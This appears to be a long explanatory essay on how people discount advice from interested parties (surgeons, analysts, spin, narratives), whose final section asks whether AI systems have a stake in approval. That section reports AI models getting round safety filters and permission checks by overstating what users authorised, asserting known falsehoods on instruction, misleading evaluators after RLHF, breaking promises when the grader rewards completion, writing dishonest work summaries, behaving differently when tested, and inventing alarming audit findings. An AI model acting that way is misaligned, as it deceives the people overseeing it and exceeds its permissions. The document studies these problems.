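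### Surgeons who admit a preference for surgery

Advisers can be biased even without being paid a bonus. *Influence of Men's Personality and Social Support on Treatment Decision-Making* describes how urologists often recommend surgery for early prostate cancer, while radiation oncologists prefer radiation. An analysis of 85,088 patients found a strong association between the specialist a man saw and the treatment he received. Some of these men had presumably gone to a specialist who offered the treatment they already wanted.

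In a 2016 article, Sunita Sah, Angela Fagerlin and Peter Ubel combined recordings of real consultations about prostate cancer with a controlled experiment to study what happens when surgeons admit to this bias. Patients trusted surgeons more after such an admission and were more likely to choose surgery. The surgeons who admitted the bias also recommended surgery more strongly. The experiment matters because the effect of the admission can't be separated from the effect of the stronger advice using the recordings alone.

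Trust rose here, unlike in the die-roll experiments, probably in part because a surgeon who says "I'm a surgeon, so I tend to favour surgery" sounds candid and reminds the patient of the surgeon's expertise, without mentioning money. Loewenstein and colleagues note that patients can take even a financial disclosure as a sign of honesty or professional standing. A manager who tells a board "I'm biased, of course, I've worked on this for two years" may benefit in the same way. The extra patients who chose surgery did not necessarily choose badly, since no single treatment is clearly best for many men with early prostate cancer.

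### When disclosure helps

People can adjust well for a stake they know about. Players in the Bonn card game discounted selfish setters' defaults by about 77%. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that experiments with encouraging results often make it unrealistically clear that the person who discloses is lying on purpose. The card game partly fits this description, because selfish setters chose the red default almost regardless of the evidence. Bias is harder to detect in a manager who sincerely believes in a weak plan.

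Their argument also applies to the discouraging results. The coin-jar advisers inflated their figures on purpose, for money, at the expense of strangers they would never have to face. People who advise the same clients for years may behave better. Loewenstein and colleagues cite Bryan Church and Xi Kuang, who found that disclosure was more effective when recipients could punish biased advisers. Christopher Koch and Carsten Schmidt found that experience and reputation can also help. Loewenstein and colleagues doubt that these conditions are common outside the laboratory, where bias is hard to detect and feedback is scarce.

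Deck and Tracy (2020), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran another coin-jar experiment in which clients could rate their advisers. The ratings restrained the advisers' bias only when the conflict was not disclosed. Deck and Tracy conclude that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. A manager who must return to the same board every quarter also has a reputation to protect, though the board can't replace the manager as easily as a client can switch advisers.

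Access to an unbiased adviser seems to help more reliably. Robertson found that disclosure improved people's estimates when they could also consult an adviser without a conflict. A study in the 2011 article by Cain and colleagues was less encouraging. People with one biased and one unbiased adviser gave less weight to the biased one, but they used the second opinion properly only under four conditions:

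- They knew that the unbiased adviser was unbiased.
- They knew that the other adviser had a conflict.
- The conflicted advice was clearly biased.
- They received both pieces of advice at the same time.

Robertson also points out a drawback of disclosure that its supporters tend to overlook. Many advisers with a conflict of interest give sound advice anyway, and a recipient who discounts it because of the disclosure ends up worse off. A board would make this mistake if it marked down a good plan because the manager's bonus depended on it.

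Outside the laboratory, people often react little to such disclosures. In a survey that Loewenstein and colleagues cite, more than 90% of patients in cancer trials worried little or not at all about researchers' financial ties to drug companies. In an experiment that Robertson describes, people were less willing to join a hypothetical trial if the researchers disclosed owning shares in a company with an interest in the results. Disclosing a payment for each patient recruited had no such effect, although that payment arguably gives researchers a more direct reason to press people to join.

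The United States has published drug and device companies' payments to doctors nationwide since 2014. *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* compared people in most of the country with people in three states that already had such laws. Trust in the medical profession fell by 0.35 points relative to those states, from an average of 15.3, though the comparison group had only 144 people. Respondents gave their own doctor a higher trust score than the profession, 20.5 against 15.4. This fits Cain's description of patients who accept that conflicts influence doctors in general but can't imagine that they influence their own doctor.

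### Labels on sponsored content

Advertising researchers have studied disclosure far more often than anyone else, usually as a label such as "#spon" on a sponsored post. In the meta-analysis by Eisend and colleagues, labels made people more likely to recognise the content as advertising, understand its purpose and resist it. People also thought less of the brand and the source, and found the source less credible.

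People who recognised sponsored content as advertising remembered the brand better, but recognising it did not change their opinion of the brand. Understanding that the content was meant to persuade them did affect their opinion. The effects of labelling the content also depended on what the label said, when it appeared and whether people noticed it. Similarly, a disclosure that board members merely register, such as a line about bonuses at the end of a proposal, may influence them less than one that makes them think about what the manager is trying to achieve.

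These results look more favourable to disclosure than the coin-jar results, but they only show how viewers react to a label. The person who wrote the post usually has no chance to rewrite it in response. In the coin-jar and house experiments, advisers could change their advice in response to disclosure, and those changes caused most of the harm.

### From inflated figures to favourable frames

If someone who gains from high guesses suggests $24, a recipient who learns of that interest knows that the number should come down. A favourable frame, however, contains no false number to correct. If a plan does succeed in 90% of cases and a board lowers that figure to 80% after hearing about the manager's bonus, the board has doubled its estimate of the failure rate for no good reason.

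The board should become less confident that the manager thinks highly of the plan. In the earlier example, if disclosure raises the suspected chance that the manager is a promoter from 30% to 90%, the chance that the plan is good should fall from 0.63 to 0.51, while the success rate stays at 90%. The board has reason to doubt that rate only if nobody has checked it. None of these experiments varied both the frame and the disclosure, so none tested whether people can discount a proposer's apparent opinion without also doubting the stated rate.

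The advisers' reaction may be weaker with an equivalence frame. A manager who already says "succeeds in 90%" can't make that description more favourable without lying, much as the die-roll advisers could do no more than recommend the worse list. With emphasis framing, a manager who feels that disclosing the bonus has settled the fairness question could still add another paragraph about speed and drop the one about cost. If disclosure does make proposers feel free to exaggerate, a board is more likely to find the effect in what the proposal leaves out than in how it words the success rate.

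The pressure to comply carries over to proposals more easily than the exaggeration does, because it did not depend on misleading anyone. Choosers could see both prize lists, knew which was better and often chose the worse one. Similarly, a board member may work out the failure rate despite the favourable wording and still vote for the plan because the manager is sitting across the table and has just explained how much depends on it.

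## Do expertise, experience and money at stake make people discount more?

Students and online volunteers made most of the judgements described so far, usually about unfamiliar things and for a few dollars. A board has read many proposals, knows its industry and spends the company's money, so it might discount a manager's wording better than those participants did. But managers gain experience too, and may learn which descriptions get plans approved.

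### Words in place of numbers

A manager whose plan has a 57% chance of working can truthfully tell the board that success is "probable", but could say the same of a plan with an 80% chance. Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025) tested whether people use vague words when they want to persuade, and whether their audience takes this into account, in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*.

In the first of two experiments, 500 American adults played senders and another 500 played receivers. Senders saw what share of the balls in a box were red, and receivers had to estimate the chance of drawing a red one. Each sender prepared two messages and chose which to send. For about half of the senders, one message gave the chance as a number and the other used one of 13 expressions, such as "improbable" or "almost certain". The researchers sometimes overruled the choice, so senders had a reason to take both messages seriously.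 Depending on the round, the sender was more likely to win a bonus if the receiver's estimate was accurate, high or low.

Senders chose words 14% of the time when they wanted an accurate estimate, 35% when they wanted a high one and 40% when they wanted a low one. Overall, a reason to persuade made them 25 percentage points more likely to choose words. The other senders chose between an exact number and a ten-point range, such as "between 55 and 65 percent". Their use of ranges rose from 22% to just over half when they had a reason to persuade. Persuaders therefore seem to favour vagueness, whether in words or in numbers.

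Thaler and colleagues think that vague words give senders an excuse. A sender who knows that the chance is 57% can deny lying if they write "probable", but not if they write "66%". The messages fit this explanation. Senders with a reason to persuade exaggerated 26% of their numbers and about half of their words by more than three percentage points. Each word was judged by the number the sender thought it would suggest to other people. Senders exaggerated the word but not the number in 28% of cases, and did the reverse in only 2%.

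Expertise helped the senders, as those who did better on a short numeracy test switched from numbers to words more readily when they had something to gain. Of all the senders, 87% said they would rather use words than numbers in real life to make it easier to withhold information.

Receivers came from the same population, but they discounted too little for what the sender wanted. For the same true chance, their estimates were 22.7 points higher when the sender wanted a high estimate than when the sender wanted a low one. Senders misled them more with words than with numbers.

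| What the sender wanted | Average error after a number | Average error after a word |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | 2.5 points | 8.7 points |
| A high or a low estimate | 12.9 points | 26.1 points |

Only half of the receivers knew what their sender wanted, and the rest had to treat honest and self-serving messages alike, so the gap of 22.7 points doesn't prove that receivers discounted badly. The informed half provide the better test. Knowing the sender's aim narrowed the gap by about 4 points for numbers, which could be chance (p = 0.097), and not at all for words. These receivers would have done best to move their estimates a further 6 points against the sender's interest after a number, and a further 16 after a word.

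Even those corrections would have helped only modestly. Without them, receivers' squared errors were 6% larger for numbers and 23% larger for words. Most senders who wanted a high estimate gave a number close to the truth, but the 30% who exaggerated most overstated it by 39 points on average. Taking 6 points off every number penalises the honest majority and barely reduces the largest exaggerations.

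In the second experiment, Thaler and colleagues asked 145 academic researchers to describe the results of published studies to 66 government policymakers, most of them civil servants. One of the studies tested whether a letter persuaded people to take up health insurance. Some researchers had a better chance of a bonus if the policymaker estimated the effect accurately, and others if the policymaker thought it was large. Researchers with the accuracy incentive used words instead of numbers 13% of the time, compared with 41% for those with the incentive to persuade. The persuaders' numbers were 13% larger than the other group's, and their words implied effects 49% larger. They seldom used "enormous", and mostly replaced words like "small" and "modest" with "considerable" and "substantial".

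Policymakers estimated effects 22% larger when they heard from a researcher who wanted to persuade them. They knew that some researchers had this incentive but not whether theirs did, so even perfect reasoning would have left some difference. Their experience did not eliminate the influence, and we can't tell whether it reduced it because no members of the public did the same task.

The policymakers also seem to have missed that the use of words hinted at a weaker effect. Among researchers who wanted to persuade, the likelihood of choosing words rose by 2.3 percentage points for each point the effect shrank. The effects ranged from 1.2 to 13.8 percentage points, so these researchers were roughly 29 points more likely to use words for the weakest result than for the strongest. Researchers who wanted accuracy showed no such pattern.

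The board learns less from "succeeds in 90%" when the speaker has a stake and would say it about any plan. But a stake makes the speaker's choice more informative when they say "a substantial improvement" instead of giving a number. A neutral speaker's preference for words reveals little about the size of the result, while the same preference in an interested speaker suggests that the number is disappointing. The policymakers appear to have drawn the opposite inference. They estimated effects 3.3 percentage points larger after words than after numbers when researchers wanted to persuade them, although this result is weak (p = 0.095).

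### What people make of silence

A manager can also leave the figure out. If boards always assumed the worst about a missing figure, as the unravelling argument implies they should, managers would have little reason to withhold one. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a game. The sender learned a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it truthfully or stay silent. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high.

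Senders revealed high numbers and hid low ones, so silence suggested a low number, but many receivers did not lower their guesses enough. For example, if senders with a 1 or a 2 stay silent and everyone else speaks, a silent sender's number is 1.5 on average, so a receiver who guesses 2.5 gives the sender one point too much credit.

The receivers' guesses were in line with what they said they believed about silent senders. They thought better of silent senders than they should have, whereas the people at the chocolate table may have been suspicious and failed to act on it. Senders predicted the receivers' guesses accurately on average, and how much they withheld depended on those predictions.

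Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when receivers did not get repeated feedback. Someone who keeps finding out what senders withheld can learn to expect worse when information is missing. A board learns this more slowly, because it may not discover that an approved plan was expensive until a year later, and it seldom finds out what a rejected proposal left out.

Filmgoers get more practice, and they lose the price of a ticket when they choose badly. Studios usually show critics a film before its release, but they sometimes withhold it. Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo note in a 2013 paper that withheld films tend to be below average, so the lack of reviews should put people off. In a companion paper, *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012), they examined 1,303 widely released films and found that withholding a film from critics was associated with 10% to 30% more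 revenue in American cinemas. Audiences for the withheld films were disappointed, which suggests that some of them had not taken the missing reviews as a warning.

Studios choose which films to withhold from critics, so these films might have done well anyway. A horror film with loyal fans, for instance, may not need reviews. An earlier draft of *To Review or Not to Review?* offers some evidence against this explanation. Among 856 films, withheld ones earned 15% more at the domestic box office but no more abroad or on DVD. If loyal fans explained the difference, withheld films should have sold better on DVD too. An advantage that came from a lack of information should have disappeared once reviews and word of mouth had spread.

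Studios withheld only 7% of the films in that draft from critics, although withholding them seemed profitable. The draft's explanation is that studios overestimate how shrewd filmgoers are. The laboratory senders judged their audience better, perhaps because their game was simple. A studio never sees what the same film would have earned with reviews. Similarly, a manager who always discloses the price can't learn whether the board would have noticed if it were left out.

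### Professional and amateur investors

Stock analysts' recommendations, such as "strong buy", "buy" and "hold", tend to be favourable, and more so when the analyst works for an underwriter that helped the company sell its shares. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are small investors naive about incentives?*, used New York Stock Exchange records to see how investors allow for this. They separated traders by trade size, assuming that institutions make most of the large trades and individuals most of the small ones.

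| Recommendation | Large traders | Small traders |
|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | Buy | Buy |
| Buy | No clear reaction | Buy |
| Hold | Sell | No clear reaction |

Large traders read stock analysts' recommendations as about one step worse than their labels, while small traders took the labels literally. Large traders also discounted favourable recommendations more when the analyst had a tie to the underwriter, but small traders did not. A 2004 draft by Malmendier and Shanthikumar reports that small traders' trades led to abnormally low returns.

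Large traders sell in response to a "hold" recommendation, which shows the scepticism we would expect from a board that understands promoters. Selling is reasonable because an analyst who wants to please a company will avoid saying anything lukewarm about it, so one who says "hold" probably has a low opinion of the stock.

This is the most encouraging evidence on professionals. It also suggests that having money at stake is not enough to make people discount, because the small traders were risking their own savings. The dinner prize in the anchoring experiment did not help people either, but the risk of losing savings is a much stronger incentive.

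It is harder to say why the large traders discounted more than the small ones. Institutions employ people who know how analysts are paid, but they also do their own research and so have less need to follow recommendations. Finding out which analysts have ties to an underwriter takes time, which is more worthwhile for someone investing millions. Trade size is also only a rough guide to who is trading, since an institution can split a large order into small ones. The direction of the large traders' reaction doesn't show that they discounted by the right amount.

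Professional investors also help to set share prices, so one might expect prices to correct for a company's flattering description of itself. In *Tone Management* (2014), Xuan Huang, Siew Hong Teoh and Yinglei Zhang studied companies' earnings press releases. They estimated how positive each release should sound, given facts such as the company's performance and risk, and treated any additional positivity as a possible attempt to influence investors.

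The extra cheerfulness predicted lower earnings and cash flow. Yet share prices rose when the cheerful releases came out, then fell back over the next two quarters. The tone also matched managers' interests. Releases were more cheerful than the facts warranted around share issues and takeovers, when a high share price helps the company. They were less cheerful around grants of stock options, when a low price helps the executives who receive them.

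The market therefore discounted too little at first, even though the releases also contained the figures. This is compatible with the skill that large traders showed with recommendations. Recommendations use a few fixed labels, so anyone can count how often analysts say "buy" and adjust for it. Nobody can tell at a glance how positive a press release should have been, and Huang and colleagues needed a statistical model to estimate it. A board has a similar difficulty when it reads the opening pages of a proposal.

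### Cancer specialists and favourable abstracts

In 2014, Isabelle Boutron and colleagues published an experiment on 300 clinicians who should have been hard to mislead about cancer trials, because they had published such trials themselves. Each read the abstract of a trial in which the new treatment had not performed significantly better on the main outcome. Half read a version of the published abstract, which put a favourable spin on the result, for instance by dwelling on a secondary outcome that looked better. The other half read a version that the researchers had rewritten to remove the spin.

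Clinicians rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10 when they read the abstract with spin. The margin of error is wide (0.07 to 1.35), so the effect could be trivial. But the clinicians were experts judging real abstracts in their own field.

The clinicians who read the spin also rated the trial as less rigorous, by 0.59 points. They may have sensed a problem with the study and still come away with a better opinion of the treatment. Keren's shoppers showed a similar split between whom they trusted and what they chose. The spin also made clinicians more interested in reading the full article, which could correct their impression if they have time to read it, but many doctors read only the abstract.

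Spin of this kind is emphasis framing, and readers can't correct for it by subtracting some amount from what the abstract claims. The experiment didn't vary who had written the abstract or what they stood to gain, so it can't measure how much readers discount spin when the author has something to gain. It does show that framing can still affect experts in a subject.

### A story that fits the record

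If a board insists on seeing all the data, the manager can't hide any of it but can still explain what it means. In *Narrative Persuasion*, Barron and Fries (2024) studied how people react to such explanations when the person giving them has a stake.

Participants playing investors saw whether an invented company had succeeded or failed in each of the past ten years. They knew that the company had changed its chief executive once during that time, but not when, and that its chance of success was constant before the change and constant again afterwards. They estimated the chance of success under the current chief executive, and more accurate estimates gave them a better chance of a £3.75 bonus.

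Each investor first received a story from another participant, the adviser. The story gave a date for the change and the chance of success before and after it. A third of the advisers gained from an accurate estimate, a third from a high one and a third from a low one. Investors knew this, but not which type of adviser they had.

In one of Barron and Fries's examples, the true chance of success was 66% under the old chief executive, who left after year 6, and 50% under the new one. An adviser who wants a high estimate can say that the change came after year 3 and that the chance of success rose from 33% to 72%. The false date credits the current chief executive with some of the predecessor's good years. The claim about the predecessor doesn't affect the adviser's pay, but it makes the whole story match the record. Advisers who wanted a high estimate systematically overstated the chance of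 success under the current chief executive and understated it under the predecessor, and those who wanted a low estimate did the opposite.

When advisers knew the truth, investors whose adviser had an interest in a high or low estimate missed it by about 15 points on average. The average error was 10 points for investors whose adviser had an interest in accuracy, according to results that Barron and Fries published alongside the paper.

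In another version, the advisers had only the ten-year record, and the investors knew this. The advisers could offer only an interpretation, so investors could have ignored them and studied the record themselves. The advisers' stories still shifted investors' estimates in the direction that paid the adviser.

Investors seem to have judged a story by how well it fitted the facts. Fit is a sensible test of a theory devised before the facts were known, but these advisers had seen the record before they wrote their stories. In another experiment, investors chose between a participant's story and a computer's. When the computer's story was the exact truth, investors preferred the participant's story 49% of the time. In later rounds, the researchers kept the computer's claim about the present fixed and changed only its account of the past. Investors were about 8 percentage points less likely to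 choose the participant's story when the computer's account of the past fitted the record well.

Barron and Fries also tested two ways to protect investors. Asking investors to form their own view of the record before they heard the adviser's story did not make them significantly more accurate. Hiding the record from the adviser, so that the adviser could not fit the story to it, did not significantly improve their accuracy either. A board that studies the figures before the manager's presentation may therefore gain less than it expects, though directors know their own company far better than these investors knew theirs.

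A manager who tells the board that "results have been strong since we reorganised" is choosing the period to be judged as well as describing the results, and can choose the starting date after seeing them. The board can test this choice by asking how the results would look if the period had started a year earlier or later.

### When honest proposers pay for dishonest ones

As a third protection, Barron and Fries told investors in every round what their adviser stood to gain. The advisers had the same instructions as before, so they could not respond by exaggerating more, as the coin-jar advisers had. Investors became more sceptical, and their estimates differed considerably less according to whether their adviser wanted a high or a low one. But the average error of investors with these advisers fell by only 0.7 points from 15.3, a change well within the range of chance.

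The likely reason is that about 30% of the stories from these advisers were true. Investors knew which advisers had a reason to lie, but not which of them were lying. The disclosure reduced investors' error by about 1.6 points when the adviser had lied and raised it by about 2.4 points when the adviser had told the truth, though the increase was not statistically significant.

If these two estimates are right, suspicion after the disclosure helps on average when fewer than about 40% of the advisers with a stake tell the truth, and does harm when more do. That figure is very uncertain, but it implies that the same discount could protect a board from one group of managers and mislead it about another group with the same bonus and a better record of honesty.

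Investors in this experiment also had a reason to keep listening to advisers they distrusted, because the advisers knew the truth. Disclosure should help more when advisers have no private information, since investors then lack that reason to listen. Barron and Fries (2025), in *Narrative Persuasion 3*, registered an experiment to test this case.

Doctors also discount good evidence because of who paid for it. In 2012, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent American internists, specialists in adult medicine, abstracts describing trials of three invented drugs. The trials varied in quality (high, medium or low), and the abstracts named a drug company, the National Institutes of Health (the government's medical research agency) or no funder. The 269 doctors who replied judged the quality of the trials accurately and were more willing to prescribe a drug after a better trial.

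Doctors were less willing to prescribe a drug when a drug company had funded the trial. Company funding reduced the odds of greater willingness by about a third compared with trials that named no funder, and by about half compared with government funding. Doctors also considered company-funded trials less rigorous, although the abstracts described identical methods.

The reduction was similar for good and poor trials, which is hard to justify in full. A company has fewer ways to tilt a large trial with proper randomisation and blinding than a badly designed one. Some doubt about the good trials is still reasonable, since a company can choose a weak rival drug for comparison or publish only the trials that went well, and an abstract may not reveal either. But those risks probably don't justify as large a reduction as a poor design does.

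The doctors could see both the funder's stake and the quality of the evidence, and they gave more weight to the quality. A high-quality trial roughly tripled the odds of greater willingness compared with a medium-quality one. When the two effects are combined, a high-quality trial funded by a company still had about twice the odds of a medium-quality trial with no named funder (3.07 × 0.68 = 2.1).

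Kesselheim and colleagues varied the funder and Boutron and colleagues varied the wording, but neither study varied both. Doctors may therefore be too harsh on a company's sound trial and too easily impressed by a favourable summary of a failed trial. These errors affect different treatments, so they don't cancel out.

Professionals come closest to discounting by the right amount when the proposer uses a familiar scale and they can compare many past uses of it with the outcomes. Large traders could do this with analysts' ratings. Vague words, missing figures, cheerful prose and well-fitted stories offer no such scale, and people discount them too little even when they know a lot about the subject. Telling people about the proposer's stake makes them warier, but unless they can also check the claim, they become warier of honest and dishonest proposers alike.

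A board can therefore have decades of experience with proposals and still not know how far to trust "a substantial improvement". It would need to know how things turned out the last twenty times its managers used the phrase, and few boards keep a record of that.

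## Does an AI system have a stake in approval, and do people think it has one?

Suppose an AI system, rather than the manager, writes the proposal for the board. For the board's purposes, the system has a stake in approval if anything pushes it towards descriptions that win approval, whether or not it has feelings. That push can come from its training, its task or the company that runs it. Because the system has no bonus or career, the board may still assume that its wording is as impartial as an auditor's.

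### Training, task and operator

Developers usually finish training a language model, an AI system that writes text, with reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, a person or a program scores them, and the training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. If evaluators tend to give hopeful project reports high scores, the model will write more hopeful reports. This gives the model a stake in approval during training. The scoring has usually stopped by the time a board reads the proposal, so the board's vote brings the model no reward, but the model keeps the habit of writing hopefully.

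An AI system has a task stake in approval when it can't continue without it. For example, an agent (an AI system that carries out a task in many steps) might need an engineer's permission to delete an old database before it can finish moving a company's records. If the engineer refuses, the job may stay unfinished, so a system that reliably pursues its task has a reason to describe the deletion as safe. Requests for permission are common enough that *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's guide to one of its AI models, has a section for users who approve steps as the agent works.

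Something close to this happened when Anthropic used Claude Mythos 5.1 internally. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, monitoring caught it working around safety filters and broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Such cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to complete the user's task and had no separate goal.

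An operator stake belongs to whoever runs the system. When a customer buys an extended warranty through a shop's chatbot, the shop gains and the chatbot doesn't. The shop also writes the chatbot's instructions, so a chatbot that follows them will serve the shop's interest. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than its other recent models to follow instructions to assert things it knew were false, when the model judged that the falsehoods would do little harm.

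The three stakes can conflict. A chatbot that was rewarded in training for pleasing customers might talk a customer out of buying a warranty that the shop wants to sell.

### More approval without more correct answers

The operator stake works much like a commission, but the training stake is less familiar. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of it in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for outputs that people rate highly or that a program predicts people would rate highly.

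The researchers trained two models that were small even by the standards of the time. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Its reward came from a program that imitated human ratings. The other wrote computer programs, and its reward depended on whether they passed the two simplest available tests. The researchers chose this reward because the people who would judge the programs mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

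Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each answer or ten minutes for each program, and earned more when they judged correctly.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, imitated preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
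| Questions, imitated ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The outputs were barely more correct after the training, so nearly all the extra approval was undeserved. In the second row, evaluators were wrong more than half the time after the training.

Nobody had asked either model to mislead anyone. The question-answering model learned some emphasis framing, such as picking out only the evidence that supported its answer, but it also made evidence up, which is lying rather than framing. The experiment can't show how much each contributed. The programming model learned to write programs that were harder to read and contained fewer of the errors people usually look for.

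Models have changed so much since 2024 that these percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The evaluators also worked under time limits, and might have caught many of the errors if they had been given an hour. But an approver with twenty proposals to read in a morning doesn't have an hour for each.

### How a framing effect turns into a habit

Training can make a trait more common without rewarding it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this in a deliberately simple simulated system. The reward depended only on the quality of the system's actions, but a second trait became more common when it tended to accompany good actions and rarer when it tended to accompany bad ones. If none of the available actions had the trait, it could not spread.

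The researchers tracked these changes with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form,

**change in the average trait = covariance of trait and success ÷ average success**

As an invented example, suppose evaluators approve 70% of plans after "succeeds in 90%" and 50% after "fails in 10%", as the board did with the outside auditor. The model first uses each wording for half of its plans, regardless of their quality, and each round of training weights each wording's share by its approval rate. The covariance between favourable wording and approval is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05, and the average approval rate is 0.6, so the favourable wording's share rises by 0.05 ÷ 0.6, or about 8 percentage points, in the first round. After five rounds, the model uses it for 84% of plans.

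If the evaluators discounted the favourable wording by 40%, and so approved 62% of the plans described that way, the model would still use it for 75% of plans after five rounds. The drift towards favourable wording stops only if the wording has no effect on approval. Real training adjusts a model in more complicated steps, so the speed is only illustrative. But as long as evaluators don't fully correct for the framing effect, training will reinforce the favourable wording, and with enough training of this kind the model would describe every plan favourably, as the promoter does.

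*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research and three other organisations, gives a more general account of these pressures. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and they tested it on several models and training methods. It can explain how favourable wording would spread if evaluators reward it, but only data from a particular developer's training can show whether its evaluators do.

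### A habit or an aim

A model may describe plans favourably out of habit, or because it works out what the evaluator wants. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, draws a similar distinction between reward-hacking and reward-seeking. Reward-hacking means earning a high reward through actions the designers did not intend, as when a boat in a video game spins in circles instead of finishing the race. The program controlling the boat has no concept of a reward. Reward-seeking means reasoning about what will earn a high reward and acting on the answer, even if that leads to good behaviour.

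A model that uses rosy language out of fixed habit does so for every audience, so a board can learn to allow for it. A reward-seeking model may use it only for evaluators who don't check its claims, which would make it harder to allow for.

It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a model is seeking reward, because a model that does what its developers want will usually score well too. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated these two motives by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader, the program that scores outputs during training, favours one style of code and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy writes code in the style it was taught the grader favours, the model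 is putting the grader's preferences ahead of the users'.

One of the choices was between single and double quotation marks. Both mean the same thing in Python, so this resembles choosing between two logically equivalent frames. The researchers first checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it usually identified that party.

They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of reinforcement learning. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. How the model weighed those other parties against each other changed comparatively little, so it was not just becoming more responsive to authority in general.

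Another test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and was then given a task that was hard to complete without it.

| What the documents said the grader rewards | Early version broke its promise | Late version broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

The late version was either the most honest or the least honest, depending on what it predicted would be rewarded. A board could therefore infer little from its honesty on a test about how it would behave with an approver who seemed to care only about results.

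The public never used these versions, which had no safety training. Other models have given weaker results. Højmark and colleagues also compared two models with versions of them that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. For one model, the average shift towards the grader's taste rose from 33 percentage points in the original to 86 in the cheating version. For the other, it rose only from 2 to 15. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

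More varied training might make reward-seeking more likely, because working out what the grader rewards can help in every task, while a narrower trick helps only in some. *Physics of RL* shows this in a mathematical toy model, but that can't establish how much variety it would take in practice.

A board is also not a grader. Højmark and colleagues count a program that monitors a model in use as a kind of grader, but the documents in their experiments described graders used in training. A reward-seeking model could plausibly treat an approving board as it would a grader, but this is an extrapolation.

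### How often agents overstate their work

Developers now measure some kinds of overstatement directly. According to Digital Applied (2026), which summarises Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, the model wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work in 4.6% of cases in one test, compared with 65.2% for an earlier model, Sonnet 4.6.

That is a large improvement, though 4.6% is still a lot for someone who reads many summaries. If the rate held in everyday work and cases were independent, an approver who read twenty summaries would have a 61% chance of reading at least one that was dishonest.

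AI systems may also behave differently in everyday work than in the test. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) describes Anthropic's findings from 886 sessions in which its staff used Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with looser safeguards. Recurring failures included presenting guesses as facts and skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1, released in September, was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had completed a task.

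Some overstatement has no obvious connection to approval. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 overestimates the novelty of minor variations on existing work. This may be an honest mistake, like that of a manager who believes in a weak plan. A board should be wary of the word "novel" in the model's proposals whether or not the mistake is honest.

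Low rates in tests are less reassuring if models behave better when they suspect a test. Anthropic analysed Mythos 5.2's internal activity in one audit and found signs in 43% of the transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that these figures don't show whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

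These tests also look for false or unsupported claims, not one-sided choices among true ones. An agent could pass them all and still write "succeeds in 90%" rather than "fails in 10%" every time. To measure one-sided framing, a developer would have to record how often the agent uses the favourable frame for good plans and for bad ones.

### Training for plain reports

Reinforcement learning can also favour accuracy, depending on what it rewards. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to investigate other AI models for hidden bad behaviour. Their first reward was higher when the auditor's findings were more alarming, and their second was for identifying a behaviour the researchers had planted. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to report conclusions it had not established.

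The auditor made its subjects look worse than they were, which is the reverse of flattery. A stake created by training can therefore bias a system's reports in either direction. An AI reviewer whose training rewarded finding faults might describe a sound plan too harshly, and a board that knew only that "AI systems want approval" would correct for bias in the wrong direction.

Rosu and Wang largely solved the problem by changing the reward. A judge compared two investigations of the same model instead of scoring each one alone, and half of the training used models with nothing planted in them. The auditor's score for avoiding false alarms stayed above 99% while the quality of its audits improved. The models with nothing planted were essential, because training only on the others would not teach an auditor when to report that it found nothing.

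OpenAI reports a broader effect from rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic training situations. The models' behaviour improved on dozens of separate tests, including in subjects the training had not covered, and the improvement persisted when testers tried to undermine it. But evaluators still have to recognise a truthful answer. Wen and colleagues' evaluators often accepted wrong answers, so rewarding the answers they considered truthful would also have rewarded persuasive mistakes.

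### What people think an AI agent wants

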